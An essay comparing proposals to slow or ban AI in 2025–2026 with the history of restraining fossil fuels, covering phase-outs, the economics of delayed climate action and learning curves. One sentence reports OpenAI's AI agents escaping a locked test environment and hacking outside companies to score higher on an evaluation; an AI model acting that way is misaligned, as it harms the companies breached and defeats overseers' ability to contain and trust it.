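# Past technologies as a guide to slowing AI: fossil fuels, phase-outs and bans

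## The comparison with fossil fuels and five ways to restrain a technology

Coal, oil and natural gas powered the industrialisation of the past two centuries, but burning them has also polluted the air of cities and become the main cause of global warming. People arguing for or against slowing artificial intelligence (AI) often cite fossil fuels and other technologies that brought both large gains and large harms. Slowing AI means any measure that makes the most capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would, from rules on the pace of development to a ban.

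Fossil fuels are the hardest of these cases because they seem to support both sides of the debate over slowing AI. If the British Parliament had banned coal in 1800, its reasons would have been smoke and deaths in the mines, since nobody yet knew that carbon dioxide traps heat. Britain would have given up steam power, cheap iron, the railways and much of the rise in living standards that followed. That looks like a disaster, but the slow response of actual governments looks bad too. Londoners had complained about coal smoke for centuries before Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956, and it acted then because a smog had killed thousands of people four years earlier. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, but governments did not agree on their first binding limits until 1997.

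So deciding for or against coal settles very little. A government in 1800, 1900 or 1960 could have chosen among several restraints, and each would have had different drawbacks at each date. It is more useful to ask which restraint to use and when.

### Five kinds of restraint

| Restraint | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A rule that nobody may make or use a technology, with no planned period of decline | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. |
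| Phase-out | A scheduled reduction of a technology already in use, down to zero or to a few exempted uses | The European Union took ordinary incandescent light bulbs off the market in steps between 2009 and 2012. |
| Moratorium, or pause | A halt that its makers intend as temporary, and that ends on a date or once a condition holds | In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they had assessed the hazards. |
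| Mitigation | Keeping a technology in use while reducing the harm it does | Scrubbers strip sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of a power station that goes on burning coal. |
| Substitution | Replacing a technology with another that gives much the same benefit with less harm | LED lamps give the same light as incandescent bulbs for a fraction of the electricity. |

Governments seldom use one of these methods alone. The European Union's phase-out of incandescent bulbs relied on substitution, because shops already sold other kinds. The moratorium on gene splicing turned into mitigation in 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead under containment rules. A moratorium only delays a harm, so its value depends on what people prepare in the meantime.

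The labels also don't always fit the measures. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a pause in commercial whaling, to be reviewed by 1990. The pause is still in force and is now effectively a ban for the countries that accept it. Newspapers described a 2023 European Union rule as a ban on petrol cars, but it was a phase-out that lowered the emissions limit for new cars in steps until 2035 and let owners keep the cars they had. People expect a ban to bring a sudden loss and a pause to be temporary, so a wrong label can decide an argument before anyone has looked at the measure.

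### The Statement on Superintelligence and the bill that followed

The debate on AI also blurs these terms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. That was plainly a call for a moratorium. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, is harder to classify. It concerns AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the institute's own account, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in force at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and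 the public strongly supports it.

One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put it under the heading of a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

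"Conditional prohibition" is a better name than "moratorium", because a moratorium ends when its condition holds. The statement sets two conditions that must hold before the prohibition may be lifted, but it does not promise that it will be lifted then. The signatories seem to disagree about whether the halt is temporary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, spoke of what the world must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats the halt as a stage on the way, while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to build superintelligence at all.

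Besides Bengio and Fry, Hardin lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. With the statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person may want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

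The institute proposes a substitute for the systems it would prohibit. Its supporters want companies to build controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, which they believe would deliver most of what people want from AI. If they are right, the prohibition would sacrifice little of AI's benefit, but it would sacrifice much more if the largest benefits require the most general systems. Much of the disagreement about the statement is over which of these is true.

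In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a stricter version of the prohibition into a bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, drops the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also impose a moratorium on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written its rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill therefore combines a permanent prohibition, a conditional pause, and a licensing scheme that amounts to mitigation.

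Sanders and Casar's bill also sets a lower threshold. The institute means systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the bill would cover systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban that broad may well cover products close to those already on sale, which would make it more disruptive than the statement.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in their own names. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but President Donald Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and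 56 in the Senate.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July 2026 fits none of the five kinds of restraint, and commentators on both sides misread it for that reason. Its signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research behind the next AI systems. They wanted the means to impose a restraint later, and did not ask anyone to slow down.

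They explained that no company could manage this alone because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself.

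The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces the letter's full text and the names in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. When he wrote, there were 1,224 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also stressed the senior executives among the signatories. The letter is less representative of opinion inside the companies than it sounds. By one rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

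Because the request was so modest, people with incompatible aims could sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed while promising to fight any permanent pause. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected opponents' complaints that companies were seeking rules that suited them, that they were naive about China, and that they wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Another opponent, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if they were split like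 that over the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) then went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. The models of 2026 were strong enough, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk.

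His plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under the definitions above, this is mitigation that also slows AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that two rivals replied. Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment.

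The US government preferred to mitigate AI's risks without slowing its development. At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of several companies, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. At the signing, Trump described a race with China that will have one winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

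In November Amodei proposed a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but two of his five principles are small moratoria, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Under one, a company that trains a much more capable model could not use it to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Under the other, regulators could block the training or deployment of any model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power, but he gave no values for them. The other three principles (risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators) are mitigation.

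The thresholds bring Amodei closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than his language suggests, since both would hold a system back until somebody has shown that it is safe. But they place the burden of proof differently. The statement would let nobody proceed until scientists and the public are satisfied, while Amodei's law would let companies proceed until an agency finds that a particular model falls short.

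At the same time, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day version of the waiting period in the proposed law, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when he thought the only sane thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85. Casar responded by renewing the call for a prohibition, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

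Amodei rejects a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that the first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. If so, the dispute is about diplomacy and verification; otherwise, Amodei has to defend his confidence that companies can build these systems safely, and Mowshowitz finds no real argument for that in Amodei's essay.

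Other critics doubt the companies' motives. A Financial Times column, which appeared in The Irish Times as *'I told you so' will be too late*, lists the natural suspicions that the companies may want relief from a ruinously expensive race, a comfortable cartel with compliant regulators, or a way to avoid outside regulation. The columnist still supports a slowdown, because banking, drugs and nuclear power are rightly regulated too.

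### Both sides cite history

That last argument relies on a historical comparison, and nearly everyone in the debate makes one. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, likens pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. Others point to the withdrawal of CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer. The Financial Times column cites Britain, which began to regulate drugs seriously only after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei thought cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best comparison for the time being and wanted testing modelled on the US aviation regulator. He added that the strongest systems may come to look more like nuclear materials and need harsher measures. Sanders and Casar already make a nuclear comparison, describing their maximum penalty of 20 years in prison as similar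 to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Comparing AI to an older technology suggests whether and how to restrain it. Electricity suggests no restraint, aeroplanes suggest mitigation, CFCs a phase-out, and nuclear weapons something close to a prohibition. Someone who accepts the comparison has partly accepted the policy, so it matters a lot whether the older technology resembles AI in the respects that made the restraint succeed or fail.

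## Fossil fuels: would a ban or an earlier phase-out have been better?

A comparison of AI with fossil fuels depends on the year chosen, because the case for restraining coal was very weak in 1800 and very strong by 1990. Barnett's comparison uses electricity in 1880, when it was a new technology, while the comparison with CFCs uses a technology that had been on sale for half a century. It is fairer to judge a ban, a phase-out and inaction at several dates (1800, 1900, 1965 and 1990), using the knowledge and alternatives available at each.

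For simplicity, suppose the choice binds every country. No government has ever had that power, and the 2026 climate talks show how much the assumption leaves out.

### 1800: no substitute for coal

In 1800 Britain mined about 15 million tons of coal a year, far more than any other country in Europe. Most of it heated houses and fired breweries, brickworks and forges. Steam engines burned only a small share, and waterwheels still drove more machinery than steam did.

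The main alternative to coal was wood, and Britain had too little land to grow it on. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in 1800 with firewood would have taken woodland covering about a third of England and Wales. Replacing the coal used in 1850 would have taken one and a half times their whole area.

Economists disagree about how much growth coal brought in the following century. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, compared European cities near coalfields with cities farther away, before and after coal-powered machinery became available. This comparison could mislead if people had looked hardest for coal near cities that were already growing. To address this, Fernihough and O'Rourke used the location of rock some 300 million years old, which no city's growth can have affected. Much of Europe's coal lies in or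 near this rock. They found that coal strongly influenced city size from 1800 onward and explains around 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2007. They used coal rents, coal prices and the price of firewood to estimate how the Industrial Revolution would have gone without British coal, or without any coal in Europe. They concluded that Britain's deposits contributed a negligible amount to growth, though the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes this answer as admittedly speculative.

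I would not treat either number as an estimate of the losses from a ban. A city near a coalfield could grow by drawing people from elsewhere, so the 60% probably overstates what Europe as a whole would have lost.

Clark and Jacks relied on the prices of the time, which reflect what buyers would pay for a little more or less coal and may be a poor guide to the effect of losing all of it permanently.

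The harms of coal that people could see in 1800 were smoke and mining accidents. Edward I had forbidden London's kilns to burn coal in 1307 because of its smoke, but the kiln owners largely ignored him. Mitigation was a better response to both harms than a ban. Taller chimneys carried smoke away from the street, and Humphry Davy's safety lamp of 1815 reduced the risk that miners would set off an explosion.

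Even knowledge of global warming would have done little to justify banning fossil fuels in 1800, because less than 3% of the carbon dioxide emitted from them so far was released before 1900. A government with that knowledge could have let people burn coal for another century and still acted before nearly all of the emissions occurred.

### 1900: smoke that slowed growth

By 1900 Britain was mining about 225 million tons of coal a year. Coal fuelled the railways, the steamships, the steelworks and the first power stations, and mining accidents killed about a thousand people a year.

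Smoke killed many more people, though nobody could count them at the time. The economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon have since estimated the toll for the 1850s. Hardly anyone measured air quality then, so they inferred each district's coal use from the industries its people worked in. A one-standard-deviation increase in coal use, roughly the difference between an average district and a distinctly smoky one, raised infant mortality by 6–8%. Industrial coal accounted for about a third of the gap in death rates between town and country.

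Smoke also held back the growth that coal made possible. In *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, Hanlon (2016) found that heavy industrial coal use substantially reduced long-run employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911. This is compatible with Fernihough and O'Rourke's result, because cheap coal nearby attracted industry while the smoke from burning it made workers ill and the city a worse place to live.

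Hanlon's result weakens the case for doing nothing, because even a government that cared only about growth had a reason to want coal burned more cleanly. Parliament passed a rule against black factory smoke in 1875, but towns seldom enforced it against local employers.

Arrhenius's 1896 calculation was a much weaker reason to act than it now looks. He estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5–6 °C, but he expected the change to take a very long time and thought a warmer world would be pleasant. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström published measurements that seemed to show the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would change little. Ångström was wrong, but most scientists sided with him for decades.

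A ban in 1900 would have stopped the trains that carried food into the cities. A phase-out would have needed something to replace coal, and hydroelectric plants like the one that opened at Niagara Falls in 1895 could be built only where there was falling water. So the best available policy was mitigation, and governments could have done far more of it than they did.

### Coal plants and infant deaths in the United States, 1938–1962

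Over the next half-century, coal moved from fireplaces to power stations. The American shift provides unusually good evidence on when a harmful technology is worth having. *Canary in a Coal Mine* (Clay, Lewis and Severnini, 2016) examines whether a new coal-fired plant raised or lowered the death rate of babies living nearby.

A ban and an earlier phase-out were both possible. Fossil-fuel power plants released their smoke almost untreated, but they let nearby homes replace kerosene lamps and coal stoves, keep food cold and pump water indoors. The average American farm family without electricity spent more than ten hours a week fetching 1,400 gallons of water from a well.

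Clay and colleagues digitised yearly federal records of about 500 of the largest steam-electric plants, which produced over 90% of the country's coal-fired electricity. The records cover 270 plants that opened between 1938 and 1962 and more than 1,000 new generating units at existing sites. They matched the plants to each county's yearly infant mortality rate.

Clay and colleagues mainly used a difference-in-differences comparison. Pollution from a plant fell off sharply about 30 miles away, so they compared counties within 30 miles of a new plant with counties 30 to 90 miles away. Infant mortality in the two groups moved in parallel in the years before construction, so the plant was the likely cause of any divergence after it opened. They then repeated the exercise with every addition to coal capacity, including new units at old plants, and found effects of similar size.

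A new plant added, on average, 0.6 infant deaths per 1,000 live births in nearby counties, an increase of 2.1%, but the effect differed with how much electricity a county had. Clay and colleagues divided the counties at the median by their electricity in 1940, measured once by generating capacity and once by the share of homes with electricity. In counties above the median, new plants clearly raised infant mortality. In counties below it, they had no significant effect, and most of the estimates pointed slightly towards fewer deaths.

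Clay and colleagues interpret this as two large effects cancelling each other out, and several of their other results support this interpretation. Hydroelectric plants, which brought electricity without smoke, reduced infant mortality. In the counties with little electricity, new coal capacity led more homes to get running water and modern stoves. Babies there also fared better where more families had cooked with coal, since those families had the most indoor smoke to get rid of.

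Before about 1950, extra coal capacity was associated with fewer infant deaths, and afterwards with more. Clay and colleagues attributed most of this reversal to the build-up of plants in each area. Added capacity lowered infant mortality during the first ten years after a plant opened in an area, but later additions raised it. Each new unit emitted about as much smoke as the one before it, but by 1950 about 94% of American homes had electricity, so few were left to connect.

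A ban on coal plants in 1938 would therefore have led to more infant deaths, mostly in places with little electricity, while leaving the plants alone caused infant deaths in places that had plenty. The right rule depended on the place and the year, and one that suited a farm county in 1940 was wrong for Chicago in 1955. Clay and colleagues also tested three ways to keep the electricity and reduce the smoke: taller chimneys, earlier hydroelectric dams and fabric filters called baghouses. The technology for all three existed throughout the period. Each would have cost less per infant life saved than the $1 million that economists estimate Americans in 1940 were implicitly willing to pay to prevent one death.

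These results cover only infants and local effects, and they leave out carbon dioxide. Some smoke also reached the comparison counties, which probably makes the estimated harm too small, and taller chimneys would have sent part of it even farther. For AI, the question is whether each further advance will bring less benefit than the one before, as each further power plant did. Many people on both sides of the debate expect the opposite, and if they are right, the coal pattern is a poor guide to when restraint becomes worthwhile.

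### 1965: a warning without a plan

By 1965 fossil fuels supplied more than nine-tenths of the world's commercial energy. They powered nearly every car, ship and aeroplane, and factories used natural gas to make the nitrogen fertiliser that a growing share of the world's food depended on.

The evidence on climate was now much better than Arrhenius's. The chemist Charles David Keeling had measured carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii since 1958 and found that it rose every year. In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. In it, a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle predicted that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25% by 2000, which might be enough to change the climate markedly.

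The remedy the panel discussed was spreading reflective particles over the oceans to send more sunlight back into space. It did not propose burning less coal or oil.

A ban in 1965 would have caused famine. A phase-out with a fixed end date would also have been hard to defend, because nobody knew what would replace oil. Nuclear reactors produced less than 1% of the world's electricity, and solar cells were so expensive that they were useful mainly on satellites. Still, about four-fifths of all the fossil carbon dioxide released to date has been released since then, so even modest steps could have prevented a lot of emissions. Governments could have required filters on power stations, paid for research into other sources of energy and taxed the dirtiest fuels. Cleaner air would have made those steps worthwhile even if Revelle's panel had been wrong about the climate.

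### 1990: the first date at which a phase-out was clearly possible

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments have scientists assess climate research, published its first report in 1990. Its scientists were certain that human emissions were substantially increasing the greenhouse gases in the air. They expected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if nothing changed, and they calculated that emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to keep carbon dioxide in the air at its 1990 level. They wrote that unequivocal proof of the extra warming from these emissions was unlikely to appear in the temperature record for a decade or more.

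Alternatives existed by then, at least for electricity. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, and gas-fired plants emitted roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants for the same output. Solar panels remained expensive, partly because few people had bought any.

Fossil fuels also continued to kill people through air pollution, as they do today. McDuffie and colleagues estimated about 1 million deaths for 2017, Lelieveld and colleagues 5.1 million for 2019, and Vohra and colleagues 8.7 million for 2018. Much of the difference comes from how steeply each group thinks the risk of death rises with the amount of fine particles in the air. Even the lowest figure is close to the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

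An overnight ban in 1990 would have removed nearly nine-tenths of the world's commercial energy, so it would have been no more sensible than one in 1965. The serious choice was whether to start a phase-out or wait. Any estimate of what was lost by waiting depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the climate researchers Sanderson and O'Neill have tried to model.

Sanderson and O'Neill used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's simple model of the world economy and the climate. Each run begins in 1970 and allows no cuts in emissions until a chosen start year. From then on, the model searches for the cheapest path that keeps warming below a limit. Because nobody knows how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, what clean energy will cost or how much weight to give to future generations, they ran 1,000 combinations of assumptions about these. The results below give the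 peak annual cost of cutting emissions, as a share of world GDP, and when that peak comes.

| Warming limit | Start in 1990 | Start in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 15%, in 2085 | 18%, in 2080 |
| 1.5 °C | 17%, in 2070 | 35%, in 2035 |

Thirty years of delay raised peak spending only slightly for the 2 °C limit. For 1.5 °C, the delay doubled the peak and brought it forward by 35 years, so soon that Sanderson and O'Neill doubted whether anyone could manage the spending. The exact percentages are not very reliable. For the 2020 start, they also give central estimates of 16% for 2 °C and 25% for 1.5 °C, and the results vary widely across their runs.

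The required speed of the cuts shows the effect of delay more clearly than the peak cost does. Had the world started in 1980, the cheapest path to 2 °C would still have allowed emissions to grow by 6% per decade until 2020. They actually grew by 24% per decade. Starting in 2020 required cuts of 30% per decade for two decades, and waiting another five years raised that to 45%. So the ideal early policy would have been much milder than a ban, slowing the growth of fossil fuels for several decades and bringing net emissions to zero only late in the twenty-first century.

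The model treats the world as a single economy, so it cannot show that poor countries had more to lose from an early phase-out. It also leaves out deaths from smoke, and counting them would strengthen the case for acting early. Finally, it assumes that clean energy gets cheaper every year whether or not anyone uses it, so that by 2010 it costs 36% of what it cost in 1970. In reality, solar power became cheap largely because people bought it, so an earlier start would probably have made it cheap sooner.

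The targets also look easier to meet than they are because the pathways to them assume large-scale carbon removal. To meet the 1.5 °C limit, a world that started in 1980 would have to remove 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2075, and one that started in 2020 would have to remove 18 billion tonnes a year by 2058. Newer removal methods, which exclude planting forests, now offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

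Sanderson and O'Neill also ran the model without a temperature limit, balancing the cost of cutting emissions directly against the damage from warming. These runs are the best evidence in their work for waiting. The start year hardly changed the typical path, because in most runs the cheapest course involved little cutting before 2020. The model discounts future costs and takes into account from the start that clean energy will become cheaper, and both favour waiting. Delay still did harm, since 18% of the runs that started in 1980 stayed below 2 °C, compared with 5% of those that started in 2020. How bad the delay looks depends a good deal on whether one accepts a firm limit on warming and how much one cares about people who will live in 2100.

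The best-known estimate of the cost of delay is larger than Sanderson and O'Neill's. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, concluded that each decade of delay raises the cost of reaching a climate target by about 40% on average. It reviewed 16 studies containing 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair reached the same target, but action began later in one of them. Sanderson and O'Neill found that the total discounted cost of staying below 2 °C rose by only about 20% over the four decades from 1980 to 2020.

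Part of the gap probably comes from the dates studied. Many of the simulations that the Council reviewed compare starting around 2010 with starting in 2020 or 2030, when the world had already used up much of its room for further emissions. Sanderson and O'Neill's figures support this explanation. For the 1.5 °C limit, a further year of waiting cost $1.3 trillion in 2010 and more than $5 trillion in 2020. Because delay was fairly cheap at first and became expensive later, it is hard to draw a single lesson about acting early.

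The 40% is an average of very different results. In one of the studies, waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of a strict target by 50% to 700%, depending on the model, and waiting until 2030 put the target out of reach. A few simulations found that delay saved money. The Council of Economic Advisers had to leave out the cases in which the target became impossible, because they have no cost to compare, so the average may be too low.

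The Council gave two reasons for the rising cost. While governments wait, companies keep building coal plants that are expensive to abandon, and inventors have little reason to work on replacements. The Council also found that it helps if some countries start on time. In one study, a ten-year delay by every country raised the cost of meeting a strict target by 43–700%, but if the richer countries began on time, the increase was 29–300%. This matters for AI because companies and governments often argue that slowing down is pointless unless everyone does it. For the climate, at least, acting first helped, although cutting emissions does not give a country's rivals a weapon, as slowing AI might.

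### The international phase-out in late 2026

No authority can bind every country, and governments have been slow to agree even on wording. The United Nations climate convention dates from 1992, but only in 2023, at the COP28 conference in Dubai, did nearly 200 countries call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". According to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on the negotiations, a growing coalition had wanted the text to commit countries to phasing fossil fuels down or out, but settled for less. The Dubai text has no schedule for reducing coal, oil or gas, so it does not amount to a phase-out.

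At the next attempt, in Belém in Brazil in 2025, a group of around 80 countries asked for a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers resisted, and the final agreement did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil then wrote its own roadmap and published it on 3 November 2026. It suggests three phases between 2028 and 2033 in which countries would draw up plans and change their energy systems, according to The New Arab's *Ahead of COP31, Brazil offers a global fossil fuel exit plan* (2026). The COP30 Presidency, the Brazilian team that ran the Belém talks, describes the roadmap as voluntary and not open to negotiation.

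The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement, for the first time since 2009. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any wording on fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the European Union, then refused to adopt a text that left the subject out. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union instead in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Writing for the Third World Network, which speaks for developing countries, they say the EU threatened to walk out and that many poorer countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of money. Both accounts agree that requiring consensus gave a minority a veto.

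Some governments have started to work around that veto. In April 2026, Colombia and the Netherlands held a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, the first devoted to moving away from fossil fuels, and 57 countries attended. Tuvalu and Ireland will host the next one in 2027. In Antalya, around 80 countries also signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean.

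Emissions have almost stopped growing. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil fuels to release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, which is 0.4% less than in 2025 but far more than the roughly 23 billion tonnes released in 1990. Much of the fall comes from oil, because the conflict in Iran disrupted supplies and raised prices, while emissions from coal rose by 0.6%. At the current rate, the world will emit enough within four years to pass 1.5 °C of warming, which the UN's environment programme now considers unavoidable. Demand for energy is still growing, but solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the increase in 2026.

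## Substitution: why replacements come late and how they can be hurried

The technologies that now hold back emissions are old inventions. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, eleven years before President Johnson's advisers warned about carbon dioxide, but solar panels supplied almost no electricity for the next half-century. In 2026 they should cover at least 10.6% of the world's electricity demand, according to IEA PVPS (2026), the International Energy Agency's solar research programme.

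Part of the delay was technical, since the early cells were inefficient and hard to make. But a substitute also starts out expensive and stays expensive while few people buy it or work on it. Meanwhile, the harmful technology keeps attracting money and improving.

### Lock-in, from one coal plant to a whole industry

Economists call it lock-in when the equipment, skills and interests built around a technology make it hard to leave. Lock-in begins with a single plant. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $40 repays construction and $30 covers fuel and staff. A solar farm that can sell at $44 is much cheaper, so nobody should build the coal plant.

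Once the coal plant is built, though, its owner can't recover the construction money by closing it, and will keep it running as long as electricity sells for more than $30. The solar farm at $44 can't displace it. Solar has to cost less than $70 to prevent a new plant and less than $30 to close an old one.

The $70 is invented, but the $44 is the actual global average for large solar farms in 2025, from the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026). It also found that more than 90% of the large renewable projects completed that year produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. Because that comparison is with new plants, we can infer little from it about how soon the old ones will close.

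Coal plants commonly run for 40 years or more. If a country's coal plants were evenly spread in age and it built only clean plants from now on, half of the coal plants would still be running in 20 years. The share would be higher worldwide, because China has more than half of the world's coal capacity and built most of it after 2005.

Mines, railways, power lines and a workforce that knows how to run boilers grow up around coal plants, and they make the next plant cheaper to build than it would be in a country without them. The owners, the miners and the towns that depend on their taxes also have reason to oppose a phase-out. *Differential Technology Development* argues that the first technology to arrive tends to set technical standards and shape the regulations that later ones must meet.

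Fossil fuels still receive large investments and subsidies. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that investment in fossil-fuel supply fell by only 2% in 2025, to $1 trillion, while investment in renewable power fell by 9.5%, to $690 billion. Governments spent $725 billion on direct fossil-fuel subsidies in 2024, more than the $436 billion invested in solar power worldwide the following year.

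Preventing new coal plants is much cheaper than closing existing ones, and each year of delay allows more to be built. AI may differ because the chips in a data centre become outdated within several years, so they commit their owners for less time than a coal plant does. But businesses that have reorganised around AI could be just as reluctant to give it up.

### Learning curves: how long a tenfold fall in cost takes

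The American engineer Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, which one formula describes:

C = C₀(Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, the number of units manufacturers have made so far, and C is the cost of a unit at that point. C₀ and Q₀ are the values of C and Q at the starting date, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which the unit cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

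Sandberg gives a learning rate of about 20% for solar panels, which makes b about 0.32. Each doubling of cumulative output then cuts the cost by 20%, so a tenfold fall takes about 10.3 doublings (0.8^10.3 ≈ 0.1), or nearly 1,300 times the original cumulative output. If cumulative output grows by 25% a year, it doubles every 3.1 years and the tenfold fall takes about 32 years. At 50% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years and the fall takes about 18 years.

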